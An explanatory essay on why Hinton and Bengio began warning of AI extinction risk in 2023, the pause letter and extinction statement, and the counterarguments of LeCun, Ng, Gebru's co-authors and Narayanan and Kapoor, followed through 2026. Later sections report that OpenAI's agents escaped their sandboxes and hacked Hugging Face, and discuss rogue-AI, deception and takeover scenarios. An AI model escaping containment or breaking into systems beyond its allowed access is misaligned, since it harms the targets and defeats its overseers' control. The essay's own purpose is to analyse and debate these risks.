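Hinton had long thought that computer models were inferior to the brain and would stay so for decades, though accounts differ on how many. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or fewer, according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. By May he recalled his old estimate as 30 to 50 years or longer, in an interview that Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* summarises. That November, in WNYC Studios' radio programme *Geoffrey Hinton*, a New Yorker editor who had interviewed him put the old estimate at perhaps 100 years. In all three accounts he came to expect general-purpose AI sooner than he once had, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views.

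His technical reason concerned how digital systems learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections. Two computers with the same weights behave identically, so a company can run 10,000 copies of one network and give each copy different data. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to perform better on its data. The copies then average these changes, and each adds the average to its weights. The copies are identical again, and each has learned something from the data given to the others.

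People can't do this, because every brain is wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and a pupil has to rebuild the knowledge from those words. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, a figure Bengio has quoted in support of Hinton's argument. At that rate, reading out a trillion 16-bit weights would take some 13,000 years. Many of those bits are redundant, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap would still be wide after a very large correction.

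Hinton described a trade-off between analog and digital hardware in his abstract for a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Analog hardware could learn with very little power by exploiting the quirks of each device, but the knowledge is lost when the device fails unless a newer one slowly learns to imitate its outputs. Digital hardware uses far more energy but allows exact copies. It can also run backpropagation, a learning procedure that scales better than anything yet found for analog hardware. Brains are analog in this comparison. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also noticed that language models had far fewer connections than a brain yet knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, which suggested to him that the machines might have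 the better way of learning.

Engineers had been averaging weight changes for years, but networks trained this way could now hold a conversation and do some commonsense reasoning. Hinton's argument shows that a digital system can learn quickly, but not that it would try to take control. For that, he relied on a separate claim that more control would help a system able to set its own sub-goals achieve almost any goal. The pooling also happens mostly in training. The copies of a chatbot that talk to customers normally have fixed weights, so they do not instantly share what each customer tells them.

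### "I'm not a policy guy"

Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, and the New York Times published the news on 1 May. According to Popular Science, he then explained on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked there. He also gave his age, 75, as a reason for leaving. Hinton had little to object to at Google and left to get a voice somewhere else, so his departure was not exit in Hirschman's usual sense.

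Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, reports that Hinton was receiving a request to talk every two minutes and planned to share his views with the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk. Hinton described himself as a socialist who opposed private ownership of "the means of computation", and he expected to disagree with American officials about national security.

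Yet he had no plan to offer. "I'm not a policy guy," he told the Guardian. He said he had suddenly become aware of a danger and wished he had a remedy as simple as "stop burning carbon". Six months later, his only advice was that clever young people should work on the problem. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, because companies and countries compete and the technology is so useful in medicine.

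In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton disclaimed expertise in social policy and then opposed a particular rule. He did something similar in 2023, when he told the New York Times that companies should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them. That is a policy, though he didn't say who would enforce it. He does not fit Pielke's roles well. He was raising an alarm, whereas a science arbiter answers factual questions and an issue advocate presses for one option. His modesty about remedies was reasonable, but he was confident that competition would defeat any attempt to stop, and he had no special knowledge of politics to support that judgement.

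### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio, who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, had accepted a policy role years before 2023. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he did not think about harmful uses of his work because his systems were so far from human ability. After companies began to deploy deep learning widely, he started talking with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities about ethical and legal limits. These discussions led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018. From 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. He favoured rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

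He already considered policy his business by 2023, when he changed his view of the danger. He had read the argument that AI could be dangerous in 2019, in a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the risk of losing control of machines more capable than people. He followed the reasoning but still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he continued to feel good about his research.

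When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better. As far as he could tell, its developers had changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. This upset his expectations, because he had argued in his own papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that neural networks lacked. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply them. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. (TIME reported a "visceral" reaction on first encountering ChatGPT, which is more dramatic than the fault-finding he describes himself, but it too has him adjusting over a whole winter and much of the spring.)

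In much of the essay, Bengio explained why this was so hard to accept. Researchers want to believe that they do good, he wrote, so it is painful to think they may have contributed to something very destructive, and tempting to settle for a reassuring argument. He often thought about his 20-month-old grandson. A BBC headline had described Bengio as "lost" over his life's work. He denied saying so, but he had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around bringing something useful to society.

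This may explain why Russell's book left Bengio unmoved in 2019. It doesn't show that he was right in 2023, because people can be drawn to alarm too, and he admitted that his own thinking was probably still biased. He asked people on both sides to avoid certainty, but he didn't think uncertainty justified waiting. He cited a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant playing down a nuclear chain reaction, to which he gave a 10 percent chance, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. The AI100 panels had mostly sided with Fermi. Bengio thought that scientists should not make claims they cannot support, but that people who have to make decisions should take precautions before the science is settled.

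### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Bengio was among the first to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to oversee. Other AI research could continue.

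The signers also wanted governments, in the meantime, to introduce regulators dedicated to AI, a system for tracking large amounts of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. The AI100 panel had thought such general regulation misguided in 2016. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signers replied that this point had come.

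The Decoder counted 1,125 signatures soon after the launch, including those of Bengio, Russell, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. Hinton did not sign. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

The second appeal was a single sentence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did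 not, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted. Eric Horvitz signed too. He was the other chair of the AAAI panel, whose members had once suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that its organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks from AI seriously, because they thought people found it difficult to voice concern about those risks. Most researchers in a field may be worried while each assumes that the others would laugh, and a public list of names corrects that assumption. To attract such a broad list, the statement committed nobody to a remedy, much like the research letter of 2015, so the heads of three companies could sign it and continue training models.

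### What the signers of the pause letter meant

Newspapers tended to assume that anyone who signed the pause letter agreed with everything in it. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), decided to ask signers what they believed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, from retired academics to chief executives, on five continents. Participants read and approved how the paper represented them.

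Almost none of these signers had expected a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) found in *Why They're Worried* that several did not agree with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, explained that signers weigh up such a document, and that on average its sentiment matched his own.

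The signatories wanted attention from different audiences. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought companies might welcome one, since each was afraid to slow down alone. Others were addressing governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Many wanted the public to know how little developers understood their own systems. Winfield called the developers' approach bad engineering, and Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said that civil engineers do not test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it.

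Most signers did not fear extinction, but a few did. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter mentioned some of the signers' other worries, such as propaganda and job losses, in a sentence each. It did not mention several others they raised in interviews, including people's emotional attachment to chatbots, better phishing emails, the low pay and distress of workers who label data and moderate content, and the energy that large models use. It also gave no sign that many signers thought its central request was unrealistic. The signers did share a belief that development was moving too fast and that the free market should not be left to manage it.

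Struckman and Kupiec did this study as coursework and are open about its limits. The sample was small, people chose whether to reply, and the authors shared much of the signers' concern. Most of the interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, when it was already obvious that no company would pause, so some signers may have lowered their expectations in hindsight. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that everyone who signed the pause letter believed AI threatens human extinction. The extinction statement is better evidence of that belief because it made almost no other claim.

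### Why the safety community had not campaigned

These warnings had not come earlier, although people who worried about extinction had been organised for well over a decade. Many of them had thought it a mistake to try to slow AI down. Three months before the pause letter, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, criticised that attitude in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote that her colleagues had cheerfully attempted to design a safe superintelligence, an enormously ambitious project, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious because it would mean coordinating many people.

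Grace had collected safety researchers' reasons for not campaigning to slow AI down. One was that if careful people slowed down, reckless ones at other companies or in China would win the race. Another was that regulators would not understand the technology. Safety researchers were also often friends with AI developers, which gave them some influence inside companies, and a public campaign would look like a betrayal. Some feared that developers would come to see them as Luddites. Grace agreed with another writer that the subject was close to taboo.

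On friendship, she answered that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them to be cautious is hardly an attack. She also argued that restraint was not unusual, because researchers in most countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of human embryos, even though both might well be profitable.

On the race she used some simple game theory. Two sides each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Grace then changed the game so that building destroys everything, and both sides lose 10 units whoever built. In a third version, destruction follows half the time. One side's average results are these:

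| | Ordinary arms race | Building always destroys everything | Building destroys everything half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other side builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is the better choice in an ordinary arms race, regardless of what the other side does, but it is never the better choice when it always ends in destruction. In the third game, the best choice is to copy the other side, so two sides that trust each other can both refrain without sacrificing anything. With these numbers, racing is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and never if it is above 90 percent. Grace warned that the numbers are invented, and extinction is obviously worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. Counting it as a larger loss would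 lower the first threshold but not the second, because a side whose rival is building anyway faces the same chance of destruction whether or not it builds. Grace argued that people who believed in a large risk of extinction had no good reason to assume they were in an ordinary arms race.

The model does not address the hardest part, which is disagreement about the risk. Two sides that disagree about it think they are playing different games, and the less worried side will build. Persuading people that the risk is real is therefore more valuable than Grace's colleagues had assumed, and this was roughly the aim of the 2023 statements. However, there is no evidence that her essay led to the pause letter. She was describing her own part of the community, and she noticed that the people she argued with were already starting to agree with her.

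### Comparing the causes

The best-supported explanation for why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came first. Bengio's case is almost a natural experiment. He had known the argument since 2019, and his job and established policy role were the same in the winter of 2022, but the models performed better. Other equally eminent researchers used the same models and were not alarmed, so surprise at the models can't be the whole explanation. Hinton and Bengio each had an additional reason to think human-level AI was close. Hinton's reason was his comparison of digital and biological learning, while Bengio had a method of his own that he thought might supply what the models lacked.

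Respected peers probably influenced other researchers more than they influenced Bengio and Hinton. Bengio praised Hinton's Cambridge lecture for explaining why human-level systems would soon become superhuman, but he had signed the pause letter two months before Hinton gave it. They are old colleagues and may have talked earlier. Baeza-Yates disliked the letter but signed it because its main signers were famous enough to make an impact. Many researchers were apparently worried already. Grace noted in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. The events of 2023 made it easier for such people to say what they already believed.

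Employment seems to have affected what researchers asked for much more than whether they gave a warning. Hinton's own explanation, freedom from an employer, is only partly right. In March 2023, while he still worked for Google, CBS asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he answered, "It's not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Two months later, Horvitz of Microsoft, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and many other serving staff signed the extinction statement, so people could evidently warn of catastrophe and keep their jobs. But few asked their employers to stop. At its launch, the pause letter had the names of three researchers from DeepMind, one developer from Google and nobody from OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Bengio, who had a university post, could both warn of catastrophe and call for a pause.

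Campaigning organisations explain the form the warnings took. The Future of Life Institute wrote to hundreds of researchers personally, weeks before it published the pause letter, and without that work most of them would presumably have expressed their concern only to colleagues or not at all. Such work takes staff and money, and Musk, who signed the letter, had given the institute $10 million in 2015. *FLI Open Letters* shows that the institute had been organising such letters for eight years, though none of the earlier ones had asked companies to stop training their models. Because the institute's effort was constant, it does not explain the sudden success in 2023 very well. Money is also a poor explanation for the two best-known converts. Hinton had sold his company to Google for $44 million and gave up a job there, while Bengio cast doubt on the value of his own research. In Jacobs's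 terms, their beliefs conflicted with their interests, although leaving was easier for Hinton, who was 75 and wealthy, than it would be for most people.

Politicians and journalists mostly sought out researchers after the warnings had begun. Many requests came after Hinton announced his resignation, and on 4 May the White House met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the safety of their products. CBS had interviewed Hinton in March, presumably because ChatGPT had already made AI a popular subject. The demand gave researchers a much larger audience and a reason to keep talking, but it did not cause their worry. It fits Haas's account, in which governments turn to experts when they are uncertain about a problem.

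### Where Hinton and Bengio stand now

Hinton has become much more involved in policy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes his work since leaving Google as a campaign to convince governments, companies and citizens of the danger. By then he had also won a Nobel Prize. In 2023 he had said he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. Two years later he suggested designing AI systems to have something like a mother's instincts, as Shein (2025) reported in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*. A baby, though less intelligent, has a good deal of control over its mother. Nobody knows how to build such an instinct into a machine, so the idea is only a direction for research.

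Both men also signed a 2025 appeal, organised by the Future of Life Institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This was a considerable step for Hinton, who in 2023 had not signed a request for a six-month delay and had called it naive to expect anyone to stop.

At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Bengio warned that AI systems might deceive their creators and that powerful people might misuse them for political advantage. He still placed catastrophic harms fairly close, "three to 10 or 20 years" away. According to Futurism, a journalist in the audience complained that he had passed over existing harms, such as fake videos. Bengio now has two policy roles that are somewhat in tension. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence for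 governments without recommending particular policies, and in October 2026 he publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies.

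## Why did other leading researchers reject the warnings?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, was not alarmed by the chatbots that worried them. Other well-known researchers also rejected the warnings of 2023, but their reasons partly conflicted. LeCun and Andrew Ng thought extinction highly implausible and feared that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell distrusted the same companies and wanted more regulation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. All of them recommended policies to governments, so they had policy roles as much as Bengio did.

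### Rules for products, freedom for research

LeCun and Ng discussed the pause letter soon after it appeared, in a conversation transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. LeCun said that delaying research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He supported regulating products, as governments do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes, but thought that regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make technology safer. He cited the Ottoman Empire, which had stopped the printing press and, he said, turned a region that led in mathematics and science into an intellectual backwater. Ng doubted that competing laboratories and countries would slow down voluntarily, and thought a law forcing them to would be terrible innovation policy.

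Ng later drew the distinction for American senators in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a car. Regulators can judge whether a blender is safe, but they learn little from a motor's horsepower, because a weak motor and a strong one can both drive a dangerous medical device. He therefore opposed rules based on the computing power used to train a model, such as those in President Biden's executive order. But he also asked Congress to make large platforms share information with researchers and journalists, to put heavier duties on applications that reach more people, and to fund agencies to estimate AI's risks.

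This is the AI100 panel's sectoral argument with a better analogy, and general-purpose models pose the same problem for it. The analogy is also flawed because engineers know what a bigger motor will do before they build it, whereas developers often discover what a bigger language model can do only after training it.

LeCun and Ng also drew the line for regulation in different places. In a letter titled *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng classed a large general-purpose model as technology, which governments should leave alone, and the chat service built on it as an application. LeCun said in the conversation that OpenAI no longer did research, only product development, and that governments might want to regulate products that endanger the public. His distinction would let a regulator inspect GPT-4 itself. This fits Gieryn's account, since what counts as protected "research" depends on who is using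 the word.

### Is extinction plausible?

LeCun had argued in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador that a system will not dominate people unless it has a drive to dominate. Humans have this drive because they are a social species, and he saw no reason for AI to have it. This answers the scenarios in most films better than it answers Hinton's argument about sub-goals, which doesn't assume such a drive.

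LeCun also thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligent system would fail to give it good objectives. He expected future systems to be much more controllable than the language models behind ChatGPT because they would have a new design. Companies have since continued to scale up language models, so his argument applies to systems that nobody has built yet.

Ng told the senators that on extinction "I just don't get it". He complained that most of the arguments amounted to saying it could happen, and that he could no more disprove this than prove that radio signals from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. As an improvement he suggested listing the steps to a catastrophe, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. His example covered the next 100 years:

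- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading systems fail to notice or stop it: 1 in 100.
- It gains the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons: 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million. At that rate, AI would cause extinction about once in a billion years on average. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, but the method at least requires people to say which step they dispute.

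The second and third of Ng's numbers have to be the chances of those steps given that the earlier ones have already happened. A system that had gone rogue without its developers noticing would probably be good at hiding from other systems too, and those systems might share its faults if companies had trained them in similar ways. Because the three figures are multiplied together, raising each one tenfold makes the result 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher, and nobody has the data to determine the right figures. Ng also estimated only one route to disaster.

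Both men said what would change their advice, which researchers who thought it "too early" for regulation had rarely done. When an audience member asked when a pause would be a good idea, LeCun answered that developers should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm, but that nobody should ban research. Engineers had made cars and aircraft safe by correcting faults as they appeared. This approach works when the first serious failure is small enough to learn from, and people who fear extinction doubt that it will be.

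Ng also made an exception to the rule about research. He approved of the limits that biologists agreed on at Asilomar in 1975, because viruses could escape from a laboratory and infect people. He rejected the comparison with AI only because he considered an AI escape implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". So he and Bengio disagreed less about the freedom of science than it seemed. If Ng came to believe that an AI system could escape and do serious damage, his reasoning would support containment.

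### The argument from regulatory capture

LeCun and Ng also suspected that large companies were encouraging the alarm. According to the general argument about regulatory capture, a large company may gain from a rule that costs it money, because the rule burdens smaller competitors more. If a licence cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of its revenue. Regulators also tend to consult large companies, which employ many of the experts. In AI, a strict rule might help large companies with closed models by shutting out open models altogether, since anyone can download and alter an open model's weights and its developer cannot supervise how strangers use it.

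In a 2023 post that Futurism quotes, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture of the industry. A fuller copy in *Regulate Us!*, a forum thread, shows that his charge against Hinton and Bengio was different. He wrote that they were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research, and that if their "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. Ng questioned the motives of a wider group. He told the senators that non-profits raise money by inventing threats to fight and that individuals earn speaking fees by raising alarm, though he allowed that some of the worried people were sincere.

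Companies on both sides of the debate lobby for rules that suit them. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described technology companies divided over open models and lobbying regulators accordingly. LeCun's employer gave away its models and had its own reasons to oppose restrictions on them. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during that year's safety summit in England, argued that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture and that some of the large companies' challengers also wanted government to intervene. Several of the largest AI companies later opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, which is evidence against the view that they want all such rules.

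A company can profit from a warning that is true. Fire-alarm manufacturers gain from fire regulations, for example, but fires are still a real danger. Evidence of a commercial motive is a good reason to check whether a proposed rule exempts small developers and whether it would bind the people who wrote it, but a poor reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, especially when Bengio, who has no AI company to protect, gives the same warning.

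People who suspect AI companies of shaping regulation for their own benefit can still disagree about how much regulation they want. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing makes harm more likely. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Much the same suspicion leads LeCun to conclude that governments should leave research alone.

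### Present harms and the people responsible

The pause letter's organisers cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell on the dangers of ever-larger language models. The informal title refers to a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The paper led to Gebru's dismissal from Google. Its authors did not welcome the citation, and within days they published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" were already present and followed from "the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

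They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including marking synthetic text and images so that people can recognise them, which they had themselves proposed in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They were unsurprised that a longtermist organisation would write such a letter, but dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it (quoted in Axbom, 2023). In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation.

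Part of this argument is that legislators have little time, and an hour spent on extinction is an hour not spent on biased software or the pay of people who label data. Ng, who agreed with the four authors about little else, made the same point to the Senate. The strongest answer is that the two concerns compete less than they seem to. Many signers of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec that they worried about present harms, and independent audits or liability for damage would help with both present and future harms. The existence of present harms is also not evidence against future ones. Still, it matters which problem a legislator has in mind, because a law that requires tests for catastrophic abilities does nothing for a badly paid content moderator.

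The other part, which concerns blame, has held up better. When people describe an AI system as a mind with plans of its own, the company that built and deployed it can seem less responsible for what it does. This issue arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had employed Mitchell as its chief ethics scientist. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident. His view matches that of Gebru and her co-authors. People who fear loss of control can accept it too, since a company may be fully to blame for a system it can no longer control.

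The group has remained critical. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attacked the industry's promises in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. The same year, Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued that developers should not build fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people grow as people give up control. This argument does not rest on a claim about superintelligence, but it is much closer to Bengio's worry than the quarrel of 2023 would suggest.

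### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor set out the most developed alternative to the warnings in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI "normal" because they saw it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

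The prediction depends on separating several processes that people often conflate. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations slowly reorganise around them. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models were the invention, AI code editors were the product, and early adopters made simple apps for themselves. Extremely personalised software might come later. A laboratory that speeds up invention still can't make a hospital retrain its staff, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformative effects to take decades even if the models improved quickly.

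They preferred policies that build resilience to policies that restrict AI. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) quotes their definition of resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". For instance, a hospital with good offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used. They opposed nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in few hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a defence of the essay, they called nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They also thought that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

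They also distrusted estimates of catastrophic risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of earlier fires, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. This counts against Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million as much as against alarming ones. They wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right instead of acting on such estimates.

Slow adoption protects against some dangers, such as mass unemployment, which can't arrive faster than employers change how they work. It protects much less against misuse, because criminals don't need a committee's approval to adopt a new model, or against an accident inside the company that trains one. OpenAI's agents did not have to spread through the economy before they broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that resilience is designed for these cases, and that better-defended targets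 would suffer less. But in their 2026 defence they concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in it may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. Their recommendation therefore depends on governments getting better at ordinary policymaking, and they themselves describe the American federal government as sclerotic.

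The essay also does not argue against regulation in general. A review in Jotwell notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws about present problems such as deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage. Gebru and her co-authors could accept most of the essay's policy proposals while rejecting any suggestion that existing institutions were coping.

### The objections in late 2026

Some of these arguments are forecasts about what AI can do, and more than three years of progress have tested them. In 2023 LeCun said that language models had an extremely superficial understanding of reality and often produced convincing nonsense. Ng imagined human-level AI after another 30 or 50 years of progress. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten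 the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). It is no longer fair to describe what the best models produce as convincing nonsense. LeCun's examples from the physical world have held up better. He noted in 2023 that no robot could clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, and no household robot yet does such work reliably.

LeCun has narrowed his view accordingly. In a speech to the United Nations' Open Source Week, he said that language models were smart in just two areas, coding and mathematics, where they could "invent new things a little bit" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He reasons that a computer can check a program or a theorem automatically, so a model can learn from its own attempts, and he thinks self-improvement hardly applies elsewhere. He may well be right about the mechanism, but within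 months "a little bit" understated what the models could do. The exception for coding also makes it harder for him to reassure people about self-improvement, because AI systems are themselves software.

LeCun hasn't changed his conclusions. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that progress in many separate fields would be too gradual for a superhuman system to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학*). He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents and that Amodei was "deluded". He said the agents had done exactly what their developers asked, and had got out because the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

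That diagnosis is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with two things he said in 2023. He had compared safety work to designing seatbelts before anyone had invented the car, but a badly designed sandbox is a safety measure that failed on a system that already exists. He had also wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, yet an agent that escapes from a developer's own sandbox can do damage before any customer has used it. Ng's confidence that AI would not escape for decades looks even less justified, because the agents did get out, although they did not threaten humanity and people could stop them. In August 2026, after the incident, The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) reported that Ng was still accusing a "handful" of large laboratories of spreading fear to obtain regulation that favours them.

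Narayanan has changed more, or at least has said more clearly what would change his mind. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, he said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. The main candidate is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, and he does not think it has arrived. In a September post, he pointed out that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies without making software engineers obsolete, because people still did the work between the tasks that they could specify. He thinks this human bottleneck keeps people in control. A fully closed loop, with AI developing its successors unaided, could remove the bottleneck, and he called such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power. Regulating it would mean regulating research,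 which LeCun and Ng had wanted governments to leave alone.

Technical progress cannot test the claims about power in the same way. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI model would have no bearing on whether three or four companies should control AI, who should answer for a break-in, or whether legislators should spend time on data labellers' wages. If anything, better models make these questions more pressing, since control of a weak technology would matter little. This creates some difficulty for critics who say both that AI is overhyped and that it concentrates power, because the advances that make concentrated power more worrying also weaken the charge of hype.

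People on all sides have continued to discuss motives. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at Berkeley and in Paris, told Libération in October that young people who resign from AI companies over extinction know they will attract attention and feel virtuous, according to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor supposes in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Both may be right about some people's motives, but that doesn't show they are right about AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends responsible scepticism about the speed and scale of change, but points out that critics can't dismiss the prospect of superintelligence as charlatanry, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously.

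LeCun also wrote in his 2023 post that very few of his academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios, and that Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell were vocal exceptions.

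## What do most AI researchers believe?

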